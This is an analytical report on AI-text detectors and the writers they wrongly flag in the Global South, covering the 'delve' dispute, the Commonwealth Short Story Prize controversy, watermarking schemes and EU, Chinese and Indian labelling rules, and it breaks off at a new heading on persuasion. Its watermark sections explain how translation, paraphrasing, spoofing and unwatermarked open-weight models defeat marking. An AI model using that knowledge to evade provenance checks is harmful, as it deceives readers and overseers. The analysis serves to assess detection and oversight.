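The Global South is a loose name for the poorer, mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia. Writers there can be at a disadvantage in three ways. Readers or detectors may mistake their variety of English for a chatbot's. Their first language may lack a reliable detector. They may also rely more than British or American writers on AI to translate and polish their work, which detectors may then flag even where the rules allow such help.

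Evidence on English learners doesn't establish how detectors treat regional varieties of English. Many people in Kenya, Nigeria and India go through school in English and use it every day at work. Although it may be their second or third language, their prose has little in common with a short TOEFL essay. Learners may risk being wrongly flagged because they have few words to choose from, while any such risk for an educated Nigerian comes from a large and formal vocabulary.

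### The dispute over "delve"

In April 2024 Paul Graham, an American investor and essayist, wrote on Twitter that a stranger had emailed him about a project using the word "delve", which he called a sign that ChatGPT had written the text. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) reports that the post drew more than 17 million views. Nigerians replied that their schools had taught them such words long before ChatGPT. One person wrote, in a reply also printed by the Nigerian news site TheCable, that professors already suspected foreign students of cheating and would now hold their vocabulary against them. Graham's only evidence was the one word, and nobody established who or what had written the email.

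Ugwuanyi's figures from a large collection of online news allow a rough check of Graham's rule. "Delve into" appeared 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words between 2018 and 2022, and 4.7 times per million in 2023. Even if chatbots caused the whole increase, people would still have written about a third of the 2023 uses.

In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' (2025) recounts how someone returned a proposal of his and asked for "a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. Olang' agrees that his writing resembles ChatGPT's and attributes this to the Kenyan primary-school leaving exam, which included a forty-minute composition. Teachers told pupils to open with a proverb, replace plain verbs with "wow words" and build balanced paragraphs. He argues that this style is the formal English of the British Empire, and that ChatGPT learned it from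 books, legal documents and academic papers. His essay is one person's account, and the accusation came from a reader, not a detector.

Olang' expects detectors to flag this style because it is even and predictable, but the evidence is mixed. Richer vocabulary made the TOEFL essays less likely to be flagged in 2023, so the "wow words" might protect a Kenyan writer from a detector based on raw perplexity. But Smirnov's trained classifiers often flagged formal human essays. Human readers may be a greater danger. Olang' describes lists of three and "not only … but also" as ordinary Kenyan school style, and the best readers of English journalism treated both as signs of a machine.

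### Did African annotators shape the vocabulary?

Alex Hern, a journalist at *The Guardian*, offered a different explanation nine days after Graham's post. AI companies pay people, often in low-wage countries such as Nigeria, to compare a model's answers and choose the better one. The companies then train the model to produce more of what these annotators preferred. If Nigerian annotators liked answers containing "delve", the model would learn to use the word.

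Hern's claim is right only if Nigerians use "delve" more than other people do. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and that had suddenly become common in scientific abstracts. They searched a collection of many national varieties of English, most with about a million words each, and found no variety in which these words were especially common. In Ugwuanyi's news collection, "delve into" was most frequent in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. Ugwuanyi concludes that the evidence doesn't support Hern. However, Hern compared Nigeria only with England and the United States, and Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still above both. The collection also includes news from after ChatGPT's release, so a high frequency may partly reflect journalists' use of chatbots.

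Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found that pairs of adjacent words that included "delve" were four times as frequent in Nigerian as in American writing. But the Nigerian figure is based on five such pairs out of about 400,000. Each use of a word normally belongs to two pairs, so "delve" probably occurred only two or three times.

Hern's explanation also requires annotators to prefer the words that models overuse. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this on people much like the real annotators. They compared a Llama model before and after training on human preferences, and listed the words that had become more frequent. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. They then recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and showed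 them pairs of machine-written abstracts on the same topic, one with many of the listed words and one with few. They excluded "delve" because it was already notorious.

The participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as statistically significant, but their test treats all 4,039 choices as independent. Their other analysis allows for differences between participants and between texts, and it implies a margin of error of about three percentage points, so there may have been no preference. Because they tested nobody from Europe or North America, even a clear preference would not have shown that Africans like these words more than other people do. Juzek and Ward leave open whether dialect, age or hurried reading would explain a preference.

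Chooi's main experiment gives the best support for the idea that annotators influence a model's style. Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators to AI developers, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi assumes that Nigerians helped to train the older model but not the newer one. For each model, Chooi compared the frequencies of word pairs with those in American and Nigerian text, using the Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The measure of style was

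*D* = JSD(model, American) − JSD(model, Nigerian),

which rises as a model moves closer to Nigerian English relative to American English. Before the training that involves annotators, *D* was similar for both models. Afterwards it had risen for Llama 2 and fallen slightly for Llama 3.1. Llama 2 also avoided contractions, preferring "it is" to "it's", as formal Nigerian English does.

The two models may have differed in other parts of their training, and the two text collections differ in more than nationality. Pairs typical of the American collection included "do you", "I was" and "and then", so *D* may partly measure how conversational a text is. The results for "delve" also count against Hern's claim. After the full training, Llama 3.1, which Nigerians had supposedly not worked on, used the word more than Llama 2 did (12 pairs against 7, in similar amounts of text). Annotators may have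 made some models more formal, but there is no good evidence that "delve" came from them.

### What detectors do with regional English

Chooi warns that detectors could wrongly flag people who write like the annotators, and asks researchers to test detectors on regional varieties of English. The closest existing test is BAID, a benchmark that Basu and colleagues published in December 2025. They report low recall for dialects. Their main results cover only human texts, so recall there is the share of texts that a detector correctly called human, and low recall means that it wrongly flagged many of them as machine-generated.

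The table gives the share of human messages flagged, followed by the share of machine-written versions flagged. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced those versions by rewriting the human messages in the same variety of English.

| Detector | Singaporean English | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 74% / 67% | 80% / 66% | 65% / 88% |
| E5-small | 65% / 9% | 29% / 2% | 3% / 0% |
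| RADAR | 75% / 99% | 48% / 99% | 28% / 99% |
| ZipPy | 2% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 1% / 0% |

Desklib and E5-small flagged Singaporean and African American messages more often when a person had written them than when a model had. The figures Basu and colleagues report for RADAR are inconsistent. They report that only half of its flags on these messages were correct. With equal numbers of human and machine messages, RADAR must then have flagged about 99% of each.

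These rates don't isolate the effect of dialect, because the Singaporean samples are text messages and the African American ones are tweets, and detectors are unreliable on any text that short. On longer school essays, Desklib flagged 13% of Black pupils' essays and 14% of White pupils'. ZipPy, which classified nearly all the messages as human, flagged about 80% of both groups' essays. Pairs of sentences with the same meaning provide better evidence that wording matters. Desklib flagged 88% of the sentences in young people's slang and 59% of their standard English equivalents, while E5-small flagged 96% of the slang sentences and 45% of the standard ones.

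BAID includes no African, Caribbean or South Asian English, and its Singaporean text messages are weak evidence of how a detector would treat a Nigerian thesis. *False Positives in AI Writing Detection* (Bendo, 2026) tested ZeroGPT and Copyleaks on only ten essays by Filipino undergraduates. Even if a detector flagged none of ten essays, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 26%.

Mixing languages may be more likely to trigger a false positive than writing in a regional variety. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an open model from Pangram on a control set of web pages, with thresholds meant to flag 1% of human text. The model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The true false-positive rates may be lower, because any machine text on the control pages counts as a false positive. Pangram's commercial detector might also do better.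 Still, a threshold set on ordinary English text evidently does little to prevent false positives on sites that publish in both English and a local language.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The best-documented accusation against a writer from the Global South concerns Jamir Nazir of Trinidad. In May 2026 his story "The Serpent in the Grove" won the Caribbean round of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and the British magazine *Granta* published it. Ethan Mollick, an American professor who writes about AI, then said on Bluesky that the story looked entirely AI-generated.

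Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that the accusers pointed to the story's many dashes, phrases of the form "not this, but that", and a flag from Pangram. *Granta* put the story to the chatbot Claude and got the response that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Nazir replied that the story was his own work and that detectors give false positives on highly polished prose. He also said that chronic illness prevents him from typing at a desk, so he dictates to speech-to-text software.

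The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, refused to use detectors because the entries were unpublished and their writers hadn't consented. Instead it spent a month questioning the regional winners and examining drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. Its director-general, Farook, announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that Nazir then won the overall prize from 7,806 entries. *Granta* stopped publishing the winners.

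Claude's opinion deserves little weight, because Claude is not a detector with known error rates. Pangram's flag deserves more. The blog post *Scanning for Pangram errors* tested Pangram on 8,029 passages scanned from 45 old books that had never existed in digital form. Pangram flagged four, and in each case the scanning software had invented the text. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that Pangram flagged three of all the stories that have won the prize since 2012. With five regional winners a year, that is three out of about 75, so even if all three flags were wrong, the false positive rate would be about 4%. The rate could be higher on new stories, which Pangram can't have seen in training.

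How strongly the flag suggests machine writing depends on Pangram's false positive rate for new Caribbean fiction, which nobody has measured. Suppose that 5% of the stories reaching this stage were machine-written and that Pangram catches 95% of those. About 2% of its flags would be wrong if the false positive rate were 0.1%, and half would be wrong if it were 5%.

The foundation examined how the story came about, which no detector can do, and concluded that Nazir didn't use AI to write it. But the foundation was judging its own winner, and its statement describes the evidence without including it, so outsiders can't check the finding.

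Some of the strongest criticism came from the Caribbean. Kevin Jared Hosein, a Trinidadian who won the regional prize in 2015, was angry that the foundation stood by Nazir, and the Jamaican novelist Marlon James mocked one of the story's similes. Global Voices also quotes the critic Lina Abushouk, who argues that "authentic" postcolonial prose had already become a formula that a model can reproduce. If she is right, the prose of people who write in the style prizes have rewarded will also resemble the model's. Later in 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African writing and also faced an AI controversy, according to Brittle Paper's *BP Interview Exclusive* (2026).

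### Universities, schools and newspapers

Accusations against students seldom become public, but in July 2025 the ombudsman for students in England and Wales published summaries of four complaints about alleged AI misconduct. According to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), three involved international or second-language students, and the ombudsman upheld three at least partly against the university. At least two of the upheld complaints therefore involved such students. The ombudsman chose which cases to publish, so they can't show how often these students face false accusations, and international students may not come from the Global South.

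Two South African universities have stopped using Turnitin's AI detection. The commentary *The Students Writing in Their Third Language Were the Ones the Algorithm Flagged* gives the dates as October 2025 for the University of Cape Town and July 2026 for the University of the Free State. These decisions remove one source of false accusations, but they don't show how often the detector was wrong about South African students.

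The other evidence is anecdotal. A Nigerian told BusinessDay, a newspaper, that she had "to water down the writing" in her thesis until a detector stopped flagging it. Prime Time News reports that Nigerian journalists and students now avoid vivid or structured phrases for the same reason. Global Voices gives a second-hand account of a Trinidadian pupil whose school sets a maximum AI score for coursework. She adds deliberate errors to stay below it, then loses marks for them. If these accounts are true, detectors can harm honest writers even when no one accuses them of anything.

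Editors in the same countries also suspect writers of submitting machine-generated text. The opinion desk of People Daily, a Kenyan newspaper, suspects that at least two submissions a day are machine-written. It judges by eye, from signs such as an unnaturally consistent style and tone. Kenyan editors presumably know Kenyan school English better than an American investor does, which may protect local writers from false suspicion. But the newspaper gives no sign of having checked its guesses, and readers who are confident they can spot machine-generated text are often wrong.

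### Relying on AI for translation and polishing

Writers in the Global South have good reasons to use AI to improve their English, since international journals and employers often expect it to be polished and a chatbot costs far less than a professional editor. It is uncertain how much more they rely on AI for this than writers elsewhere do.

If writers in one place used AI help more than writers in another, a detector would flag their work more often, even if it never flagged unaided writing. Suppose 40% of essays from Lagos and 10% of essays from London have had permitted AI polishing. A detector that flags 64% of polished essays, the rate at which Pangram flagged AI-rewritten versions of pre-ChatGPT abstracts, would flag about 26% of the Lagos essays and 6% of the London ones. The risk depends heavily on the detector and the help given. A classifier trained on Kazakh, for example, flagged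 only about 8% of edited or translated passages.

Views differ on what help from language models is acceptable. Jarrel de Matas, a researcher in Texas interviewed by Global Voices, would allow spelling and grammar correction if the writer disclosed it. The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival's short story contest forbids using language models even to edit or revise. A writer who dictates, as Nazir does, would break that rule by using one to tidy the transcript.

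Disclosure can also count against a writer. In May 2026 Graham wrote that AI-written email "makes me think less of the author", in a post quoted by the software developer Willison. Unpolished English can count against a writer too. Erica Wagner, who interviewed Nazir for *The Observer*, noted that his first message to her was misspelled and ungrammatical, and wondered what that implied about his polished story. The message is little evidence about the story, because most people take more care over a story than over a message.

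### When nobody catches the machine text

A detector with few false positives can still harm these writers and readers if it misses machine-written text. ZipPy had the lowest false positive rates on Singaporean and African American messages, but it detected almost none of the machine-written ones. A platform that relied on it would leave up fake reviews and automated spam in those varieties of English. Free detectors do no better in some other languages, as the Kazakh results showed. Where Turnitin gives no report, as in Hindi or Swahili, students who do their own work may lose marks or places to classmates who submit machine-written text.

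Undetected machine text also harms people in literature and journalism. The Commonwealth prize is free to enter, and many of its finalists are early in their careers. Every machine-written story that wins takes a place from one of them. At People Daily, the suspected submissions come from politicians and chief executives as well as students, so Kenyan readers may be reading arguments written by a chatbot under a public figure's name.

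A stricter filter could harm the same people. At the rate measured on the control pages, a search engine that removed every page flagged by the open Pangram model would delete more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual pages. A platform with moderators who read both languages could reduce this harm by using flags only to send pages to them for review.

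## Watermarks, labels and the laws that require them

Because detectors of finished text make so many errors, a common proposal is to have the companies that run language models mark text as the models generate it. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider builds into the wording so that software can recognise the text later.

The argument for marking machine-generated text depends on the claims that detection after the fact is unreliable and that marking would work better. But the best commercial detectors are much more reliable on English written wholly by a person or wholly by a machine than free detectors are on Kazakh. A watermark can have far fewer false positives than a detector, but it works only on text from providers that use one, and only if enough of the original wording survives.

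### How a word-list watermark works

The best-known scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, has three steps:

1. The provider keeps a secret key. Before each new token, a program combines the key with the preceding token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest. The favoured share is called γ and is often one half.
2. The program gives every favoured token extra weight, and the model then draws the next token as usual.
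3. To check a text, software with the key rebuilds the split at each position and counts the favoured tokens. It doesn't need the language model.

Suppose a model has written "The story shows that pride" and its candidates for the next word are "costs" (probability 0.4), "hurts" (0.3), "destroys" (0.2) and "ruins" (0.1). If "hurts" and "ruins" are on the favoured list and the program triples the weight of favoured words, the chance of drawing one of them rises from 40% to 67%. But if "Maupassant" has a probability of 0.99 after "Guy de", the model will almost always write it whether or not it is on the list, so the watermark builds up where the model has a choice of words.

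In a text without a watermark, about γ*T* of *T* tokens fall on the favoured lists by chance. If *G* tokens do, the detector computes

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the expected one. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, chance gives about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If a text has 130, *z* is 4.2, and a text without the watermark would score that high only about once in 100,000 times. For equally strong evidence, a sentence of 25 tokens would need 23 favoured ones (92%), while a text of 1,000 tokens would need 567 (57%).

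### Why fluency shouldn't matter, and when it does

This calculation doesn't depend on how predictable the writing is. The key splits the vocabulary regardless of how simple or common a word is, so a learner's plain words are as likely to be on the list as a novelist's rare ones. The provider can also set the threshold from the formula, without collecting human texts in every language. That would help in Kazakh, where suitable texts are scarce.

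But the formula treats every token as a new coin toss, which is wrong when a text repeats itself. The split depends on the preceding token, so "necklace" after "the" gives the same result every time. Suppose a 200-token text consists of 100 different pairs of neighbouring tokens, each used twice. The standard deviation is then 10, and about one human text in 740 reaches 130 favoured tokens, instead of one in 100,000. Pairs probably repeat more often in writing by learners with a small vocabulary and in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many fragments. A detector can avoid most of the problem by counting each pair once.

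Some watermarking schemes favour the same list of words at every position, because the watermark then survives rewording better. A writer whose usual words happen to be on the list would score high in essay after essay.

Deliberate forgery can also cause errors. Ghosal and colleagues describe spoofing attacks, in which someone makes other text pass for a provider's watermarked output. A more ordinary problem is that a watermark shows only that a model chose the words. A student who wrote her own paragraph and had a chatbot translate it could be falsely accused of not doing the work, even if the detector was right about the watermark.

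Suppose the university checks its 10,000 essays, 500 of them machine-written, for watermarks at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. If 60% of the machine-written essays came from providers that use watermarks, and the mark survived in 70% of those, the check would catch 210. The detector in the earlier example, with a 1% false positive rate, caught 450 but also flagged 95 human-written essays. The watermark check would flag a human-written essay only about once in ten such rounds. But if 1,000 honest students had a chatbot polish their essays, as the rules allowed, and the mark was readable in 300 of them, most of the flagged essays would be permitted work.

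### SynthID-Text

The largest known deployment of a text watermark is SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. Google DeepMind described the method in *Nature* in October 2024. SynthID-Text draws several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear more than once. It scores each candidate using a secret key and the preceding tokens. It then compares the candidates in pairs, keeping the higher-scoring one each time, until one remains and becomes the next token.

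The simplest version has two candidates, one round and scores of 0 or 1. If the candidates are different words, the winner has a score of 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time by chance. If both are the same word, such as "Maupassant", the tournament changes nothing. To check a text, software with the key tests whether the average score is higher than expected by chance.

A word list makes favoured words more common than the model would, whereas the tournament leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Google tested SynthID-Text on about 20 million Gemini responses and found no statistically significant drop in users' ratings. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make answers worse, but it doesn't show how often the mark can still be detected in an essay after a student edits it. Google also released the code for other developers to use.

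Like the word list, the tournament works only when the model can choose between words. A model has many such choices when writing an essay, but almost none when correcting "the story show" to "the story shows". Light corrections should therefore leave a much weaker watermark than a whole machine-written essay, which suits a school that allows such corrections. Translation probably falls in between, because the original fixes the meaning but leaves some choice of wording.

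### Translation, paraphrase and open models

Translation replaces every token, so if a student asks Gemini for an essay in English and uses other software to translate it into Spanish, the Spanish tokens will match the watermark key about as often as chance predicts. In tests in several languages, watermarks that were easy to detect in the original generally became weak or undetectable after machine translation. Translating the text back before checking it recovers part of the signal, because some of the original wording returns, but the checker has to guess the original language.

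However, if the student writes her own essay in Spanish and Gemini translates it into English, the English version may carry a watermark. A watermark check could then flag her honest work but miss a chatbot's essay that another student had disguised with a translator. Commercial detectors had a similar weakness in the University of Notre Dame experiment, where they flagged polished abstracts far more often than disguised ones.

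Watermarks can also be weaker in some languages from the start. Where the tokenizer cuts words into pieces, the first piece often makes the rest almost certain. In a Kazakh text with three tokens per word, only one token in three might have plausible alternatives. If 65% of those tokens and 50% of the rest are favoured, the overall share is 55%. The detector would then need about 1,800 tokens, or 600 words, to reach a *z* of 4.2. An English text with a 65% share throughout would need only about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. A watermark could therefore have the same false positive rate in both languages but detect far fewer Kazakh texts.

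Paraphrasing also limits watermark detection. Ghosal and colleagues explain that the rate at which a detector finds a watermark in paraphrased text can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the paraphrases and human writing. If that distance is 0.2, a detector that almost never flags human writing can catch only about 20% of the paraphrases. In practice, paraphrasers often leave part of the watermark in place, and Ghosal and colleagues cite experiments in which it became detectable again in longer texts. This helps when checking a large collection of posts from one account, but a student's essay may be too short.

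The largest gap in watermarking is open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Word lists and tournaments are part of the program that draws the tokens, so anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Ozaman ran KazLLM and Sherkala, the two models adapted to Kazakh, in this way. Developers can try to train a watermark into the parameters themselves, but further training can weaken it. A missing watermark is therefore not evidence that a person wrote the text.

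A provider can also keep a log of everything its model writes and compare suspicious texts with it. Logging doesn't affect the wording and doesn't depend on how many plausible words the model could choose from, but the provider has to store its users' output, and the log covers only its own models.

### What European law requires of text

The European Union's AI Act has required marks on machine-generated text since 2 August 2026. Article 50 applies to providers, which offer AI systems under their own name, and to deployers, which use the systems professionally. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text their systems generate, and must make available a way to detect it. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. That deadline has only just passed, so it is too early to know how well the marks work in practice. Breaking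 the rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July and postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. By 5 November, the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered them in 23 languages.

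Under the two exceptions that matter for text, providers don't have to mark the results of standard editing or output that doesn't substantially alter the user's input. Under the July text of the guidelines, these exceptions cover grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation, but not summaries or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. Text that mixes human and machine wording also needs a mark if the machine's part goes beyond editing.

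These rules differ from Amazon's self-publishing rules in how they treat the student's text, assuming it is long enough to carry a mark:

| How the text came about | EU: must the provider mark it? | Amazon: must the author declare it? |
|---|---|---|
| She wrote it alone | No | No |
| A chatbot wrote it | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot corrected her English | No, if the changes are minor | No |
| A chatbot translated her Spanish | No | Yes |
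| A chatbot continued her opening | Yes | Yes |

A chatbot writes, edits and translates through the same text box, so a provider would have to tell these jobs apart. The exceptions remove the duty to mark edited and translated text, but still allow providers to mark it. A provider may find it simpler to watermark every long answer. A teacher who found a watermark could then not assume that the law required it.

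Deployers must put a label that people can see on AI-generated text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. A newspaper's AI-generated summary of an article about a town council decision needs a label. An AI-generated fantasy novel doesn't, and neither does an essay that only a teacher reads, because nobody has published it. The duty can also apply outside the EU, so a Nigerian news site might have to label such text if it expects readers there.

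Text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission expects the reviewer at least to check the facts, so a spelling check or quick approval isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI system changes the substance after the review. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A newspaper can therefore legally publish a wholly machine-written article without a label after such a review, so readers can't assume that a person wrote an unlabelled article.

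### The European code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 50. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The Commission found it adequate on 8 July, and the European AI Board endorsed that finding the next day, according to Morais Leitão's legal briefing *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

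For most media, the code calls for at least two kinds of mark, such as a watermark and metadata (information stored in the file). Free-form text needs only one, because it loses its metadata when someone copies it into an essay. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that providers must watermark such text if it is longer than 200 tokens. That is about 150 words in English but only about 67 in a language with three tokens per word. The code therefore covers shorter texts in languages whose words are split into more tokens, although those texts are the hardest to watermark well.

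Providers must also make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service, so that nobody has to try each company's detector in turn. Testing each text for more watermarks will also produce more false positives. If a service checks 10,000 human-written essays for 20 watermarks, each with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it will wrongly flag about two essays.

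Teachers may not get access to these detectors. According to PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, the code restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists because it is less reliable, but the guidelines expect providers to make detection available to people who may see the content. Giving everyone access would make it easier for people to keep rewriting and testing a text until the watermark disappeared. But if only the university can check an essay, the student has no way to challenge the result.

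As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, weren't on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act if they offer their systems in the EU, but they have to show that they comply in other ways.

Neither a signature nor the law guarantees a low error rate. The guidelines define a reliable method as one that accurately distinguishes a system's output from other content, but set no maximum false positive rate. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that common benchmarks don't exist yet, so providers will begin with their own tests. A provider that tested its watermark only on long English essays would know little about its detection rate in Latvian or Maltese, both official EU languages.

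### China, California and India

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require more labelling of ordinary text than the EU's. Services such as chatbots must put a visible notice at the beginning, end or another suitable point in the text they generate, and must add a hidden label to file metadata. Users can ask for a copy without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

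The measures also require platforms to mark a post as suspected AI content if it has no hidden label and its author hasn't declared any use of AI, but the platform finds other traces of AI. A platform that relied on a detector to find these traces could put an official-looking label on a post that a person had written, and detectors are least reliable on short posts.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to mark generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them, but it doesn't cover text. The legislature postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026 to require labels on synthetic content, which it defined as audio, visual or audio-visual material. A machine-written article in Hindi or Tamil therefore needs no label under those rules, even though detectors are less well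 tested in these languages than in English.

### Rules for schools

Watermarks and labels won't appear on every machine-written essay, so schools still have to decide whether to use detectors. Banning detectors removes their errors, and it is the safest rule in a language for which nobody has independently tested the available detector. But a ban doesn't stop teachers from suspecting students. By the earlier estimates, a teacher as good as the specialist Kazakh readers would wrongly suspect 2,660 of the university's 9,500 honest essays, while Pangram would wrongly flag five or six if the essays were in English.

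A good detector could therefore protect students who write essays in English without help, both from a teacher's mistaken hunch and from classmates who cheat. Both advantages disappear if the school allows polishing, because the detector will flag many students who followed the rules.

Many schools might prefer to compromise by making the score only advisory. This changes little if the teacher sees "98% AI-generated" before reading the student's drafts, because the number may affect how she reads them. A school could reduce the risk by asking a second teacher, who doesn't know the score, to judge the drafts.

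*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* recommends treating a score as weak evidence and combining it with drafts, revision history, disclosed AI use and the author's explanation of the work. A second detector is a poor substitute for this evidence. In the study, Pangram's and GPTZero's scores tended to rise with the share of academic vocabulary, even after the researchers allowed for length. The result combines original and rewritten abstracts, so it doesn't prove that academic words cause false positives. But if two detectors react to the same features, both may flag the same formal writer, so the second flag adds little evidence.

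An interview provides evidence of another kind, though it can add a bias of its own. In the earlier example of a university with 8,000 essays by native writers and 2,000 by learners, the detector flagged 76 honest native writers and 64 honest learners. It also caught 300 machine-written essays from the first group and 75 from the second. Suppose the university then interviews everyone it has flagged. Students who submitted machine text fail to explain their essay 80% of the time, honest native speakers 10% of the time, and honest learners, who have to answer in their second language, 30% of the time:

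| | Honest students who fail | Others who fail | Share of failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native writers | 8 | 240 | 3% |
| Learners, interviewed in English | 19 | 60 | 24% |
| Learners, interviewed so that 10% of honest ones fail | 6 | 60 | 10% |

The failure rates are invented, but they show why a university can't assume that a second check will correct the bias of the first. The university might reduce the learners' failure rate by letting them answer in writing, with an interpreter or in their first language. Even then, more of the accusations against learners would be wrong, because the detector had already flagged them more often.

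Students also need a real appeal. Running the same essay through the same detector again will normally produce the same score, which adds no evidence. The university should tell the student which detector and version it used, its threshold and its tested error rates, and someone who took no part in the first decision should review the case. Drafts are useful only if students know in advance to keep them. A university that treats missing drafts as proof of guilt would wrongly punish people who write by hand or lose their files.

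Jabarian and Imas's policy cap would let a university set the highest rate of false accusations it will tolerate, but the university should require separate proof for each language that a detector stays within that limit. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%, a tester needs about 300 suitable human-written texts, with none falsely flagged. If one is flagged, the tester needs about 470 texts in total. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% would take about 3,000 texts with no false flags. Essays by language learners need a separate test, even when everyone writes in English.

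Under a 1% limit, the university couldn't yet use even the simpler version of Ozaman's Kazakh detector, whose actual false positive rate could be as high as 3.7%. The rule would delay the use of detectors in languages with few reliable human texts, and some machine-written essays would go undetected. Without it, students writing in those languages would bear the risk of an unknown error rate.

### Publishers and platforms

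A magazine that receives 2,000 stories a month can't question every author, but it could use a detector to choose whom to ask for drafts. Rejecting every flagged story would be quicker but would give writers no chance to respond. The Commonwealth Foundation spent a month examining its regional winners, which suggests that a thorough inquiry is practical only for a shortlist. A publisher that rejects machine-written prose but allows translation also has to ask authors about translation, because neither a detector nor a watermark can show whether the author wrote the original.

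At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a platform that checked a million human-written posts a day would wrongly label 1,000 of them. It can make fewer mistakes by judging whole accounts instead of single posts. If a detector flags 1% of human posts and 50% of machine posts, a person with 100 posts will have about one flag, and an automated account with 100 posts will have about 50. A rule that sends accounts with at least ten flags to a moderator would almost never affect that person.

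The calculation fails when the detector misclassifies a whole way of writing. E5-small flagged 65% of Singaporean text messages in Basu and colleagues' benchmark. At that rate, a Singaporean with 100 posts would have about 65 flags and look more automated than the automated account. The moderators should know the local variety of English, and the platform should test its detector on that variety before acting on its flags.

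### Who would bear a label on polished text

Some people would prefer a simpler rule that requires a label on every text written or edited with AI. This would prevent arguments about how much help is too much, and readers who dislike any use of AI would know which texts to avoid. But the text of a student who only used AI to correct her verbs would get the same label as that of a student who had a chatbot write everything.

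A universal label would mostly burden people who need help with their language. In the earlier example, writers in Lagos had AI polish 40% of their essays and writers in London 10%. The label would appear four times as often on the Lagos essays, even with no detection errors. The Lagos writers would have to choose between a label and unpolished English, and either could count against them.

The EU's exceptions for minor polishing and translation avoid much of this, and the guidelines also exempt assistive technology that only converts a disabled person's own input. But the exceptions depend on how much the model changes. A fluent writer may need only a few commas, which is a minor edit. A learner may need new sentences to reach the same standard, and this may count as rewriting that changes the style, even though both writers supplied all the ideas. The Commission leaves such cases to individual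 assessment, so a cautious provider might mark the learner's text but not the fluent writer's.

A publisher could reduce this inequality by replacing the single label with a short statement of what the model did, such as "translated from Spanish with AI" or "AI wrote the first draft". According to Freshfields, the code no longer distinguishes between "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content, although the optional EU icons still include separate versions for generated and modified content. Someone who wants to pass off machine text as their own can lie in such a statement, but an honest one tells readers whose ideas they are reading, which neither a watermark nor a general AI label can do.

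## Oversight of AI-written persuasion

Suppose a city invites public comments on a plan to raise bus fares, and several hundred of the 10,000 it receives are machine-written. They may come from residents who each asked a chatbot to put a complaint into good English, or from one lobbyist posing as hundreds of invented residents. The comments could look the same in both cases, so even a perfect detector couldn't show which had happened.

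Election authorities, platform moderators and others who oversee public debate may need to know whether a machine wrote a particular message, how much of the debate machines wrote, or who is running a campaign. Acting against the author of a single message requires strong evidence about that message, such as an admission. An overseer can estimate how much of the debate machines wrote without such evidence for each message, by correcting a detector's results for its known error rates. Finding out who runs a campaign requires records of accounts, payments and instructions, which may be enough without analysing the wording of the messages.

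### How well machines persuade

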